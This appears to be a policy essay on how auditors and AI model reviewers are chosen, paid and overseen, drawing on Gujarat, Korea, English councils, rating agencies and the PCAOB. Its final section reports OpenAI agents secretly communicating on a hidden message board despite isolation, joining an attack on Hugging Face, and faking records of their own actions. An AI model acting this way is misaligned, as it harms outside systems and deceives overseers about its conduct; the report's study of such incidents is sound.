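Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021) note in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* that there was little research on clients' power to hire and fire auditors, apart from a laboratory experiment by Mayhew and Pike (2004). In that experiment, participants playing auditors violated their independence less often when investors, rather than managers, could hire and fire them. A laboratory game can isolate the effect of who chooses the auditor better than a national law can, but its players had no careers or long relationships at stake.

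Korean companies have lobbied to weaken the rule. In 2023 the Financial Services Commission kept the cycle of six years of free choice followed by three of designation. In 2024 it promised relief for companies with especially good accounting governance, which later became a three-year postponement of designation. This gives companies a reason to improve their controls. But an AI regulator that copied it would have to decide which developers deserved to choose their own reviewers, and those with the most lobbyists might well be approved first.

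### England's late council audits

In English local government, a central body chooses the auditor and also holds down the fee. Until 2015 the Audit Commission, a public body, appointed the auditors of local councils. Ministers abolished it and planned to let councils choose their own, but about 98% of eligible bodies instead joined a collective scheme run by Public Sector Audit Appointments, a company set up by the councils' representative association. The company appoints each council's auditor and sets a "scale fee", which the council pays.

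So reviewed bodies will sometimes give up their choice of reviewer voluntarily, at least if this saves them money and trouble. The scheme also left auditors free to criticise. In 2020 the accounting firm Grant Thornton published highly critical reports on Nottingham's failed energy company and on Croydon's finances, and did not depend on either council to reappoint it.

But the scheme was very cheap. The Audit Commission cut fees by about 40% in 2012, when it outsourced the work of its own staff. Scale fees then fell by another 25% for the 2015/16 accounts and 23% for 2018/19, leaving them about 42% below their 2014/15 level. When Public Sector Audit Appointments awarded the contracts that began in 2018, price counted for half of each bidder's score.

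Auditors finished 87% of council audits on time for 2017/18, about 60% in the first year of the new contracts, and only 9% for 2020/21. By September 2023, 918 audit opinions were overdue. The government eventually set cut-off dates, the first in December 2024, and auditors who had run out of time formally declined to give an opinion on hundreds of sets of accounts.

Low fees were an important cause of the delays. Sir Tony Redmond, who reviewed the system for the government, concluded in 2020 that fees were at least 25% lower than the work required. Delays also grew sharply in the first year of the cheaper contracts. But fees can't be the whole explanation, because auditors had coped with the earlier cuts for several years.

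Other problems arose around the same time. After the collapse of Carillion, a large government contractor, the audit regulator demanded more evidence for figures such as the value of council buildings. Experienced public sector auditors were scarce, many councils had cut their finance departments, and the pandemic disrupted everyone's work. The new contracts for 2023/24 raised fees by about 150%, but the industry had not trained enough auditors, and higher fees couldn't immediately fix that. The backlog remained until the government effectively cancelled much of it.

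The fee cuts might have done less damage if councils had been free to pay more for a faster audit. National Health Service trusts in England choose their own auditors and had far fewer late audits. But choice may not be the reason, because NHS accounts are simpler in some ways and the government needs them promptly to prepare national ones.

English council audits show the risk of an appointing body that answers to the people who pay. Public Sector Audit Appointments did not need lenient auditors, but the councils behind it wanted low bills. A fund run by AI developers could similarly pay its reviewers too little without interfering with their verdicts. In December 2024 the government announced that a new Local Audit Office would take over the appointments.

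### The plan to assign rating agencies

Senator Al Franken's amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, would have separated choosing a credit rating agency from paying it. A new board, with a majority of investor representatives, would have picked the agency to give each structured product its first rating, and the issuer would still have paid the agency. The board could have used a lottery, rotation or some other method, and considered each agency's skills and record.

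The Senate passed the amendment by 64 votes to 35, but negotiators from the two chambers replaced it with a study. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to report within two years and then to adopt an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate, which left it free to adopt none. If it did adopt a system, it had to use Franken's version unless it found a better one.

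The SEC published its study in December 2012. Critics of Franken's plan, including rating agencies, had argued that agencies would put less effort into better methods if a lottery assigned their work. A board might also send a complicated security to an agency with little experience of that type. Investors might treat the government's choice of agency as an endorsement and stop doing their own analysis, which would repeat the harm done by putting ratings into regulations. The SEC staff drew no firm conclusion and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never adopted an assignment system.

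These objections were serious, but the SEC could have tested them. For example, it could have assigned agencies to a random tenth of new securities and compared their ratings with the ones issuers had shopped for. The plan's supporters had little money to spend on a fight that lasted years after the crisis, while agencies and issuers had a direct interest in avoiding the plan.

The SEC already had a milder remedy. From 2010, an issuer that gave an agency data for rating a structured product had to give other approved agencies access to the same data through a password-protected website. Those agencies could then publish their own ratings without the issuer's permission. An agency that used the data for ten or more products in a year had to rate at least 10% of them, so that it couldn't use the website only to look at competitors' deals.

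Agencies published very few ratings this way. The rule removed the issuer's control over access and the choice of reviewer, but agencies that weren't hired received no payment. Rating a complex security takes expensive analysts, and a harsh unsolicited rating might have annoyed a bank that was paying the same agency for other work. Reviews would probably also be rare if AI developers had to open unreleased models to any qualified reviewer but nobody paid for the reviews. Nonprofits such as METR might do some of the work, but only as much as their donors could fund.

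### What assignment does on its own

In most of these schemes the reviewed party went on paying:

| Scheme | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who sets the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The factory | The factory | The factory and auditor bargain |
| Gujarat experiment | A lottery | A research fund | The researchers, at estimated cost plus a small margin |
| Gujarat since 2015 | A lottery | The factory | Fixed in advance |
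| South Korea, three years in nine | The regulator | The company | The company and auditor bargain, but the company can't walk away |
| English councils | A central body | The council | The central body |
| Franken's plan | A board | The issuer | The agency, unless the board intervened |

Of these cases, only the Gujarat experiment changed who paid, and it made other changes at the same time, so the cases can't settle whether the payer matters once someone else chooses the reviewer. The modest rise in S&P's ratings after it began charging issuers gives a rough idea of the payer's effect. That effect is well worth avoiding, but false reports in Gujarat fell by about 80% under a package that included assigning the reviewers.

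The Korean evidence suggests that assignment helps even when the reviewed company pays, although by an uncertain amount. Assignment works by removing the threat of dismissal, so it fails if the developer can punish the reviewer in another way. Suppose a regulator assigns a reviewer to a developer for a fee of $2 million, and the developer also pays the reviewer $3 million to build custom safety tests. The developer can't cancel the review after a bad verdict, but if there is a 50% chance that it cancels the other work, giving an honest bad verdict costs the reviewer an expected $1.5 million. An assigned reviewer would need to give up such work before, during and for some time after the review.

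Paying through a fund adds protection where a developer could otherwise dispute the bill, or where bargaining over price would let one side pressure the other. A reviewer in Korea's position could overcharge an anxious developer. A fixed fee prevents this, but it has to be updated as reviews become more expensive. If a thorough review costs $1.2 million now and the cost of testing rises by 30% a year, the same review will cost about $2.6 million in three years. A fee still fixed at $2 million would force the reviewer to do a less thorough review or deliver its report late. The cost of AI tests may well rise at that rate, because systems that act on their own for days take much longer to test than a chatbot.

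### Matching a few reviewers to a few developers

A lottery is easy to run among dozens of similar auditors who all measure the same pollutants. AI reviewers are much more specialised. A team that excels at testing whether a model can help design a virus may not know how to check a developer's internal security. The body that assigns reviewers would have to run a separate draw for each subject, from a list of people qualified to review it.

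The list of eligible reviewers could be very short. If only three of six qualified reviewers can test for biological dangers, and one of those has a grant from the developer's foundation while another employs the developer's former head of safety, only one is left without a conflict of interest. That reviewer will win any draw, so it knows it will get the work whatever it does. The developer still can't dismiss it for being too harsh, which is the main benefit of assignment, but a lazy reviewer would also be hard to dismiss.

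It might therefore be better to assign individual specialists than whole organisations. A small public body could combine a biologist from one reviewer with a security expert from another, as in Brundage's proposed mixed teams. The body would need the power to borrow people from their employers, and some employers would refuse to lend their best staff to work alongside competitors.

Reviewers also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. Three-year terms like Korea's seem reasonable for AI too, although a developer might release four or five generations of models in that time, and a reviewer could become friendly with its staff. Kalkar and colleagues would let developers object to a reviewer. The number of objections would need a limit, because with only three candidates, a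 developer could choose its reviewer by successfully objecting to the other two.

Assigning reviewers by lot makes it harder to preserve the competition to invent better tests that Hadfield and Clark hope for. The assigning body could favour reviewers with better records, as Franken's board could have done, or pay a bonus for accuracy, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The bonus worked there because a second visit could measure the same chimney ten days later. An AI fund could pay a bonus to reviewers whose results matched a repeat of the same tests, but that would reward careful testing, not the discovery of dangers that neither team had thought to look for. It might also discourage reviewers from trying unusual methods. A separate budget for developing new tests would probably do more for innovation.

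Gujarat's example also suggests that whoever repeats the tests shouldn't compete with the reviewers. If three AI reviewers checked each other's work, each would have a reason to go easy on a reviewer that would soon be checking it, or to exaggerate a competitor's mistakes. The engineering colleges had neither reason, because they didn't compete for the same audits. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute could repeat the tests for AI, since they don't sell reviews.

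An assigned reviewer would still need the developer to grant access. Gujarat could close a plant for failing to submit an audit, but about 30% of plants in each group still didn't submit one in a given year, and there are signs that the dirtiest plants were among them. Under an optional scheme such as California's SB 813, assignment would give developers one more reason to stay out.

Illinois, which will require large developers to retain an auditor, could try assigning auditors without setting up a fund. Legislators could let a state agency pick the auditor from an approved list, set the fee after publishing its estimate of the costs, and add a charge to cover repeating one review in five. Developers would still pay for everything but could no longer hire the most agreeable firm.

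## The PCAOB: does a fee-funded overseer stay independent?

American company auditing already has a charge like the one Illinois could add. The charge funds the PCAOB, which inspects auditors' work, but listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a check on reviewers who depend on the companies they review, though reformers sometimes cite it as proof that an industry can pay its reviewers through a common fund.

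Audit firms pay very little of the PCAOB's budget. The PCAOB planned to spend $399.7 million in 2025, and registration and annual fees from audit firms covered about $1.3 million of that, according to its *2025 Budget by Cost Category*. Most of the rest came from the firms' clients. An audit firm that resents an inspection could not put much financial pressure on the PCAOB by withholding its small fees.

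### Enron's auditor

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, both audited the energy company Enron and advised it. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. When one of Andersen's own accounting experts objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. *The Economic Risks of Dismantling the PCAOB*, a student essay (Kim 2026), describes how Enron had been booking profits it had not yet made and hiding debts in shell companies. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm's clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

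Andersen's collapse is evidence against the argument that having many clients keeps a reviewer honest. Enron's $52 million in fees was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, but the Houston partners who ran the account owed much of their pay and standing to it. A 15% cap on the firm's income from any one client would not have caught this problem. The same could happen at a large consultancy whose small AI team works mostly for one developer.

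Large accounting firms also examined one another's procedures, under a system called peer review. Deloitte's review of Andersen, released a month after Enron's bankruptcy, was broadly favourable. The Public Oversight Board, which the profession funded, supervised the system. In 2000 the SEC wanted the board to examine whether firms were obeying the rules on independence from clients, but the accountants' trade association refused to pay for the work. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this arrangement with the PCAOB and made the funding compulsory.

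### From budget to bill

Section 109 of the Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code, bases the board's funding on what it needs to spend. The board drafts a budget and the SEC decides whether to approve it, a process the SEC described in more detail in the Federal Register (2006). The SEC also approves the total fee, which can't exceed the board's budgeted costs.

The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) shows how long the budget review takes. In March 2025 the board described its plans for 2026, and the SEC answered with general guidance. The board then sent a preliminary budget, SEC staff reviewed it in a series of meetings, and the SEC returned its comments on 26 November. The board adopted the budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026.

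The fee is lower than the budget because the board first subtracts money it already has. For 2025 the calculation was:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Planned spending | $399.7 million |
| Less changes to reserves, other income and corrections to earlier estimates | $23.5 million |
| Less the previous year's fees from audit firms | $1.3 million |
| Total to collect | $374.9 million |
| Of which from listed companies and investment funds | $346.1 million |
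| Of which from brokers and dealers | $28.8 million |

Each company's share is its average market value over the previous calendar year divided by the combined value of all the companies that pay. The PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that companies worth $75 million or less and investment funds worth $500 million or less generally pay nothing, and that larger funds count at a tenth of their value.

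Suppose a company was worth $20 billion on average in 2024, and all the payers together counted for $60 trillion, an assumed round figure. The company pays one three-thousandth of the $346.1 million, or about $115,000. An investment fund of the same size pays about $11,500. A company worth $3 trillion pays 5% of the total, or $17.3 million. On these figures, a company pays about $6 a year for each $1 million of its market value.

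Because the formula divides a fixed total, the board's income doesn't rise and fall with the stock market. Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund would instead charge a fixed percentage of capital spending, so a slump in data centre construction would leave less money for reviewers. The PCAOB's method avoids that problem, but whoever sets the total each year has power over the board.

Large companies pay most of the board's fees. When the board sent its first invoices in 2003, nearly 62% of companies and funds owed $1,000 or less, and the largest 1,000 owed about 87% of the total, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Notifies Public Companies What Oversight Will Cost*.

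A company can challenge its bill within 60 days, but only over how the board classified the company or did the arithmetic. If it hasn't paid after 30 days, it owes interest at 6% a year, and its auditor generally can't sign a clean opinion on its accounts until it pays. The rule allows a one-time exception when the company needs the opinion for an SEC filing. A listed company can hardly do without audited accounts, so it has a strong reason to pay. A levy on AI developers could work similarly if reviewers couldn't sign a report for a developer that hadn't paid the levy.

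Under section 109, the fees "shall not be considered public monies of the United States", so Congress doesn't vote on them each year, as it does on CAISI's budget. But the White House budget office still applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, which had to set aside 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million, until the following year. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 also delayed the board's budget, because the SEC had stopped work.

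The board can't use the fines it imposes to fund itself. If it could, it would have a financial reason to find more violations. The law reserves the money for scholarships for accounting students, and Congress must authorise the spending first.

### Whether inspections change audits

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In 2024 it examined 930 audits at 232 firms. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce's *Twenty Years, Forty %?* (2023) cited the board's estimate that about 40% of the audits it had recently reviewed would have serious deficiencies. The figure rose to 46% for 2023 and fell to 39% for 2024.

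These percentages are hard to interpret. A serious deficiency means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky. A high rate could mean that inspections have failed to improve audits or that inspectors have become stricter. Researchers have looked for better evidence by comparing auditors inspected at different times or never inspected.

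Foreign companies listed in the United States need auditors registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, notably China's, kept its inspectors out for years. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Auditors paid by their clients have a reason to avoid giving such warnings or reporting such weaknesses, so the result suggests that the prospect of inspection offset some of that pressure.

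Governments, rather than chance, decided which auditors the PCAOB could inspect, so differences between countries might explain part of the gap. But the results of the first inspections in China were what Lamoreaux's study would lead one to expect. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove foreign companies from American exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors, and two years later China let the inspectors in. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits whose results the PCAOB published. Kim cautions that the timing doesn't prove the threat made China give way. The case is still the best example here of an overseer gaining access because a legislature could close a valuable market.

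Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied investors instead. If investors trust a company's accounts, its share price should move more when profits are better or worse than expected. In an invented example, better-than-expected profits might raise the price by 2% when investors doubt the figures and by 3% when they believe them. Inspections began at different times for different companies, depending on the auditor and when the company's financial year ended, so Gipper and colleagues could compare companies already under the new regime with others that were not.

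Investors responded more strongly to earnings news once inspections covered a company's audits, and trading volume around annual reports also increased. The staggered start of inspections helps separate their effects from those of other Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. However, the study measures trust, and investors may trust inspected audits more than they should.

In a 2017 study, DeFond and Lennox found that when inspectors criticised more of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm gave clients more adverse opinions on those controls. It gave more of these opinions to clients whose accounts contained errors, which suggests that auditors weren't simply failing companies to please the inspectors. Fees also rose. In an earlier study, they found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that these firms were generally worse than those that stayed.

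Other results are less encouraging. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that companies did not seem to use PCAOB inspection reports to judge the quality of audit firms. They concluded that outsiders knew less about audit firms under the PCAOB than under the old system of peer review, because the new reports disclose less. By law, the PCAOB keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Gunny and Zhang (2013) found that bad inspection reports were associated with worse audits at small firms, but not at the large firms that the PCAOB inspects every year.

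The PCAOB has also been lenient with the biggest firms. In 2019 the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 audits by the four largest American firms that the board's inspection reports had found defective. The board had brought only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their staff, and had fined the firms a total of $6.5 million. Not every defective audit deserves a fine, but so few cases are hard to explain by caution alone.

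The studies make it likely that inspections improved issuer-paid audits, though probably less at the firms that audit most large companies. They don't show that a levy is a better way to fund inspectors than taxes, because none compares inspectors funded in different ways.

### The secret inspection lists

KPMG, another of the largest accounting firms, received about twice as many criticisms as its competitors in its 2014 inspection. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspections official, as a partner. Sweet brought confidential documents with him, including a list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine that year. According to federal prosecutors, a senior KPMG partner told him during his first week to remember where his paycheck came from.

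Another PCAOB employee, Cynthia Holder, joined KPMG a few months later. Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB and hoped to work for KPMG, gave her further lists in 2016 and 2017. The 2016 list let KPMG staff go back over the selected audits while they were still allowed to add to the files. The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner learned of the leak and reported it. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019, in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training exams.

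The PCAOB inspected only about 50 of KPMG's audits a year, so its inspections were useful only if KPMG had to be careful with all its audits. Once KPMG knew which audits would be chosen, inspectors could see improvement in those even if the rest had not improved.

The levy worked as intended in this case, since KPMG could not threaten the PCAOB's budget, but KPMG could offer the PCAOB's staff better jobs. Inspectors must understand audits, and the firms they inspect are the main other employers of people who do. AI developers already hire many potential reviewers, so an AI overseer would need cooling-off periods for its inspectors and should let only a few people see its inspection list. Choosing which reviews to inspect after the reviewer has closed its files would help more, because there would be no list to steal beforehand.

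### Control by the SEC

Congress originally let the SEC remove a PCAOB member only for wilfully breaking the law, wilfully abusing their authority or failing without good reason to enforce the rules. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down this protection. The president couldn't freely dismiss SEC commissioners either, and the Court held that two layers of protection left the president with too little control. The board kept its levy, but the SEC could now dismiss board members at will.

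New leadership at the SEC has led to new leadership at the board after each of the last three changes of president. In December 2017 the SEC, under Jay Clayton, replaced all five board members. The KPMG leak had given it a reason to do so. In 2021 the SEC removed the chairman, William Duhnke, and invited applications for all five seats. His successor, Erica Williams, brought record numbers of enforcement cases. She was "forced out" in July 2025, after Paul Atkins became chair of the SEC, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

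House Republicans had meanwhile tried to abolish the board. Representative Bill Huizenga had been proposing to move its work to the SEC since 2021, and in May 2025 the House put the idea into its budget bill. Supporters said this would save $771 million between 2027 and 2034. Kim explains that the figure came from extra tax revenue rather than spending cuts. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that companies would keep the money they had been paying in fees and pay tax on it at a standard 25%. The $771 million is a quarter of about $3.1 billion over eight years, or $385 million a year, which is close to the board's whole budget.

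The budget office also said the SEC would probably charge a similar fee for the same work, which would cancel most of the saving. Atkins told Congress the SEC could find about $100 million in its existing budget for the transfer. The PCAOB's inspections and registration division alone had a 2025 budget of $177.1 million, so the SEC could not have kept inspections at the same level without a new fee.

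The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision to close the board did not belong in a budget bill because its effect on federal finances was indirect, and the Senate dropped it. Supporters would then have needed an ordinary bill, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. The levy probably saved the board, at least that year, because closing a body that spends no tax money barely changes the federal budget.

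The SEC was able to shrink the PCAOB without Congress. The board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, down 9.4%, according to *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Soyoung Ho, 2025). The chair's salary falls by 52%, from $672,676 to about $323,000, and the other members' salaries fall by 42%. Atkins had said in July that he expected the SEC to consider board pay when it reviewed the budget. As an ordinary commissioner, he had voted against the board's 2008 budget over salaries. In remarks quoted by Jenkins (2026), he had argued that if the SEC didn't control the board's pay, nobody else could.

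In the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, acting chair George Botic defended the cut, noting that the new budget was only 3.7% below what the board expected to spend in 2025, since it had already been spending less than budgeted. Headcount would fall from 864 to 817 over the year. Botic said inspections in China and Hong Kong would continue at the same level.

Enforcement fell more sharply. The PCAOB finished 37 cases in 2025, down from 51, and fines for poor audit work halved to $17.6 million, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall*. Bloomberg Law reports that the board had finished most of the 37 before Williams left. Cases about how firms carried out audits fell by 18%, to 33, so the other cases must have fallen from about 11 to four. The board seems to have cut paperwork cases faster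 than serious ones, but that can't explain why fines for poor audits halved.

In July 2026 the new board, under Demetrios Logothetis, published a draft strategic plan for 2026 to 2030. *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026–2030, seeks public feedback* (Soyoung Ho, 2026) lists six goals, including focusing inspections on firms' quality control systems and enforcement on conduct that harms investors. Inspectors will still review individual audits, but it was unclear whether they would examine more or fewer of them. Logothetis borrowed the plan's slogan, "Advance, Clarify, and Transform", from Atkins's agenda for the SEC.

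A move away from inspecting individual audits would greatly affect the board's independence from the audit firms. A firm can write good procedures and still accept a client's bad figures. Critics of Europe's platform audits found a similar problem when auditors mostly checked whether procedures existed. The new emphasis on procedures may be sensible if it helps inspectors find the causes of bad audits, but it would be a mistake if it replaced rereading the audit files.

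All of these changes came from the SEC's power over the board's leadership and budget. They affected how closely the board examined audits and what it looked for, rather than its verdict on a particular audit. The next SEC might reverse them, as earlier ones did, but audit firms now know that a strict board may last only until the next election.

### Christina Ho's case against the levy

Christina Ho, a board member from November 2021 to January 2026, thinks the levy made the PCAOB too independent. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, she writes that the power to charge more than 8,400 companies gives the board "essentially unlimited funding with no meaningful oversight". Congress can refuse to fund a normal agency, and brokers have seats on the board of FINRA, which they fund. The companies that fund the PCAOB have no such control. Atkins similarly said that the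 fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers", according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

Her evidence is that the board's budget grew by 40% between 2022 and 2025, and came to exceed the budget of the agency that regulates the American derivatives market. The board had also underspent its budget by an average of more than 7% since 2018, so it had been charging companies more than it needed at the time. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, she supported the cut but called it a missed opportunity to save more.

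She also thinks the board spent its money on the wrong things. Between January 2022 and March 2025, about 27% of its enforcement orders concerned minor infractions such as late forms, which accounted for only 6% of the fines. Inspectors found more deficiencies while fewer companies had to correct their accounts, which suggests to her that inspectors were checking documentation rather than whether audits caught errors. She would prefer that Congress move the board's work into the SEC within three years and fund it through ordinary appropriations. Failing that, she would separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, have inspectors examine fewer audits at firms with good controls, and hand enforcement to the SEC.

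The complaint about paperwork seems fair, and an inspector of AI reviewers could easily fall into the same habit. The argument about restatements is weaker. Companies may be correcting fewer errors because inspections made auditors more careful, as intended. They may also have become better at avoiding formal corrections.

The evidence on the board's costs is mixed. Christina Ho cites the scholar Peter Wallison, who calculated in 2005 that the board was spending more than $500,000 per employee. The 2025 budget of $399.7 million for 945 employees comes to about $423,000 each, which is lower even before adjusting for inflation. The derivatives regulator is also a poor comparison, because it doesn't send teams to hundreds of firms to review their work.

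The events of 2025 undermine her claim that nobody can restrain the board. The SEC had approved the rising budgets because its majority agreed with them. When a new majority wanted lower spending, it got a smaller budget and much lower salaries within the year, and the fee fell by 18.4%. These events also worry people who want the PCAOB to be independent, because budget control strong enough to stop waste can also stop strict enforcement, and outsiders may not be able to tell which is happening.

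The board's defenders put more weight on expertise. Kara Stein, another member, pointed out that the law lets the board match private-sector salaries, which a federal agency usually can't do. Kim reports that in 2025 the SEC's accounting office admitted that none of its staff had experience inspecting audits. A group of scholars and practitioners also told Congress that the board's status as a private nonprofit had helped it gain cooperation in 58 foreign jurisdictions. But China still kept the board out for years.

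A good compromise would keep the levy but require the SEC to explain the effects of large budget cuts. For example, if it cut the board's budget by more than 5%, it could be required to publish which inspections it expected the board to drop.

### Building an inspector for AI reviewers

Illinois could create an AI version of the PCAOB and still let developers choose their auditors. The PCAOB budgeted $166.4 million for inspections and registration in 2024 and examined 930 audits, or about $179,000 per audit. At that rate, inspecting 100 AI reviews a year would cost about $18 million. The cost could be higher because rerunning tests on a model takes computing power as well as staff time.

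The PCAOB's largest payer probably supplies about a twentieth of its money, and most payers have too little at stake to lobby. If five AI developers shared the $18 million equally, each would pay $3.6 million. They could easily afford that, but they are few enough to lobby a governor or legislature together for a weaker inspector.

Inspectors also need clear standards and access to files. When the PCAOB opened, accountants had decades of auditing standards, and audit firms kept detailed files that inspectors had a legal right to see. AI reviewers have little beyond voluntary rules such as AEF-1, and their files contain developers' secrets. Without a legal right to see those files and a clear standard for a good test, an AI inspector would end up checking whether forms were filled in.

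A levy for the inspector wouldn't remove the original conflict of interest either, because developers would still choose their auditors. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors to firms and re-checked their work, while the PCAOB only does the re-checking. Illinois could add assignment later if inspectors kept finding that auditors had been too lenient with the developers that hired them.

Thomas's legal minimum on the levy would protect the inspector's budget, but a similar rule would not have saved Erica Williams's job. Illinois could protect inspectors from removal more strongly than Congress can, because the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling concerns the president's powers and doesn't bind the states. If its own constitution allows, the state could give inspectors fixed terms and let them be removed only for misconduct, with a published reason.

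## Unpaid reviewers who still depend on the developer for access

METR refuses payment from the developers it reviews, so a developer can't punish it by withholding a fee. But the developer still decides whether METR gets access, which employees it may question and often what it may publish. METR has no legal right to see a developer's files, as PCAOB inspectors do with audit firms. In October and November 2026, shortly after METR finished an unpaid investigation at OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenAI announced new terms for outside reviewers.

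### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the team took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The credits were worth about 5% of METR's spending in 2024, and METR could probably afford to buy that much now. But money alone would not have bought the 1,300 or so agent transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

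The findings were bad for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a secret message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions, on a small scale. So an unpaid reviewer can publish bad news about its host. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference three weeks earlier, so the report is weaker evidence that METR could have revealed something OpenAI wanted to hide.

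OpenAI set the dates the team could investigate, and the agreement limited the team to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, lists what the agreement left out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether the planned repairs were adequate. The agreed scope also excluded the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May and the breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI would probably care more about these subjects than about how the agents cooperated.

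OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could describe the terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

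Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This worry affected their "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A paid reviewer might soften a report to keep one client, but METR had a reason to be gentle with OpenAI so that other companies would invite investigators too. Conflict-of-interest rules would not cover this motive, because nobody at METR would gain money from it.

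The team also had little time at OpenAI, which first gave it two days and then invited it back twice, for six days in total. It had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken a small part in the attack. According to readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the online forum LessWrong, one AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious. The team saw no sign that the AI had done this on purpose. Even so, outside reviewers shouldn't have to depend on a developer's own model to judge closely related models.

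One of those readers argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return when its data proved incomplete, and that they learned much more from the report than they would have from OpenAI's own account. Both sides have a point, because the investigators seem to have reported honestly, but OpenAI had a lot of influence over what they could see.

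### Unpaid work under a confidentiality agreement

METR has accepted similar limits in less dramatic reviews. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint exercise with several developers, each company approved which of its private information METR could disclose.

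METR can avoid these limits when anyone can download the model. METR lists 22 assessments on its website and marks three of them "No company involvement". All three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers publish the model weights. A reviewer can test those models for as long as it likes and publish what it finds, but it can't see how the developer trained them or uses them internally.

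Public criticism has not ended METR's access so far. In May, METR said that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before. OpenAI also signed a new agreement with METR after the Hugging Face report. These cases suggest that reviewers are far from certain to lose access after a critical report, at least while politicians and journalists are paying attention. A developer could still respond to criticism by narrowing the next review, which outsiders would find harder to notice than the end of the relationship.

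### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also need employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces posts in which he said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents think.

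Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the firings had frightened their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

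OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. In a statement reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the company had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI was about to sign contracts with outside assessors.

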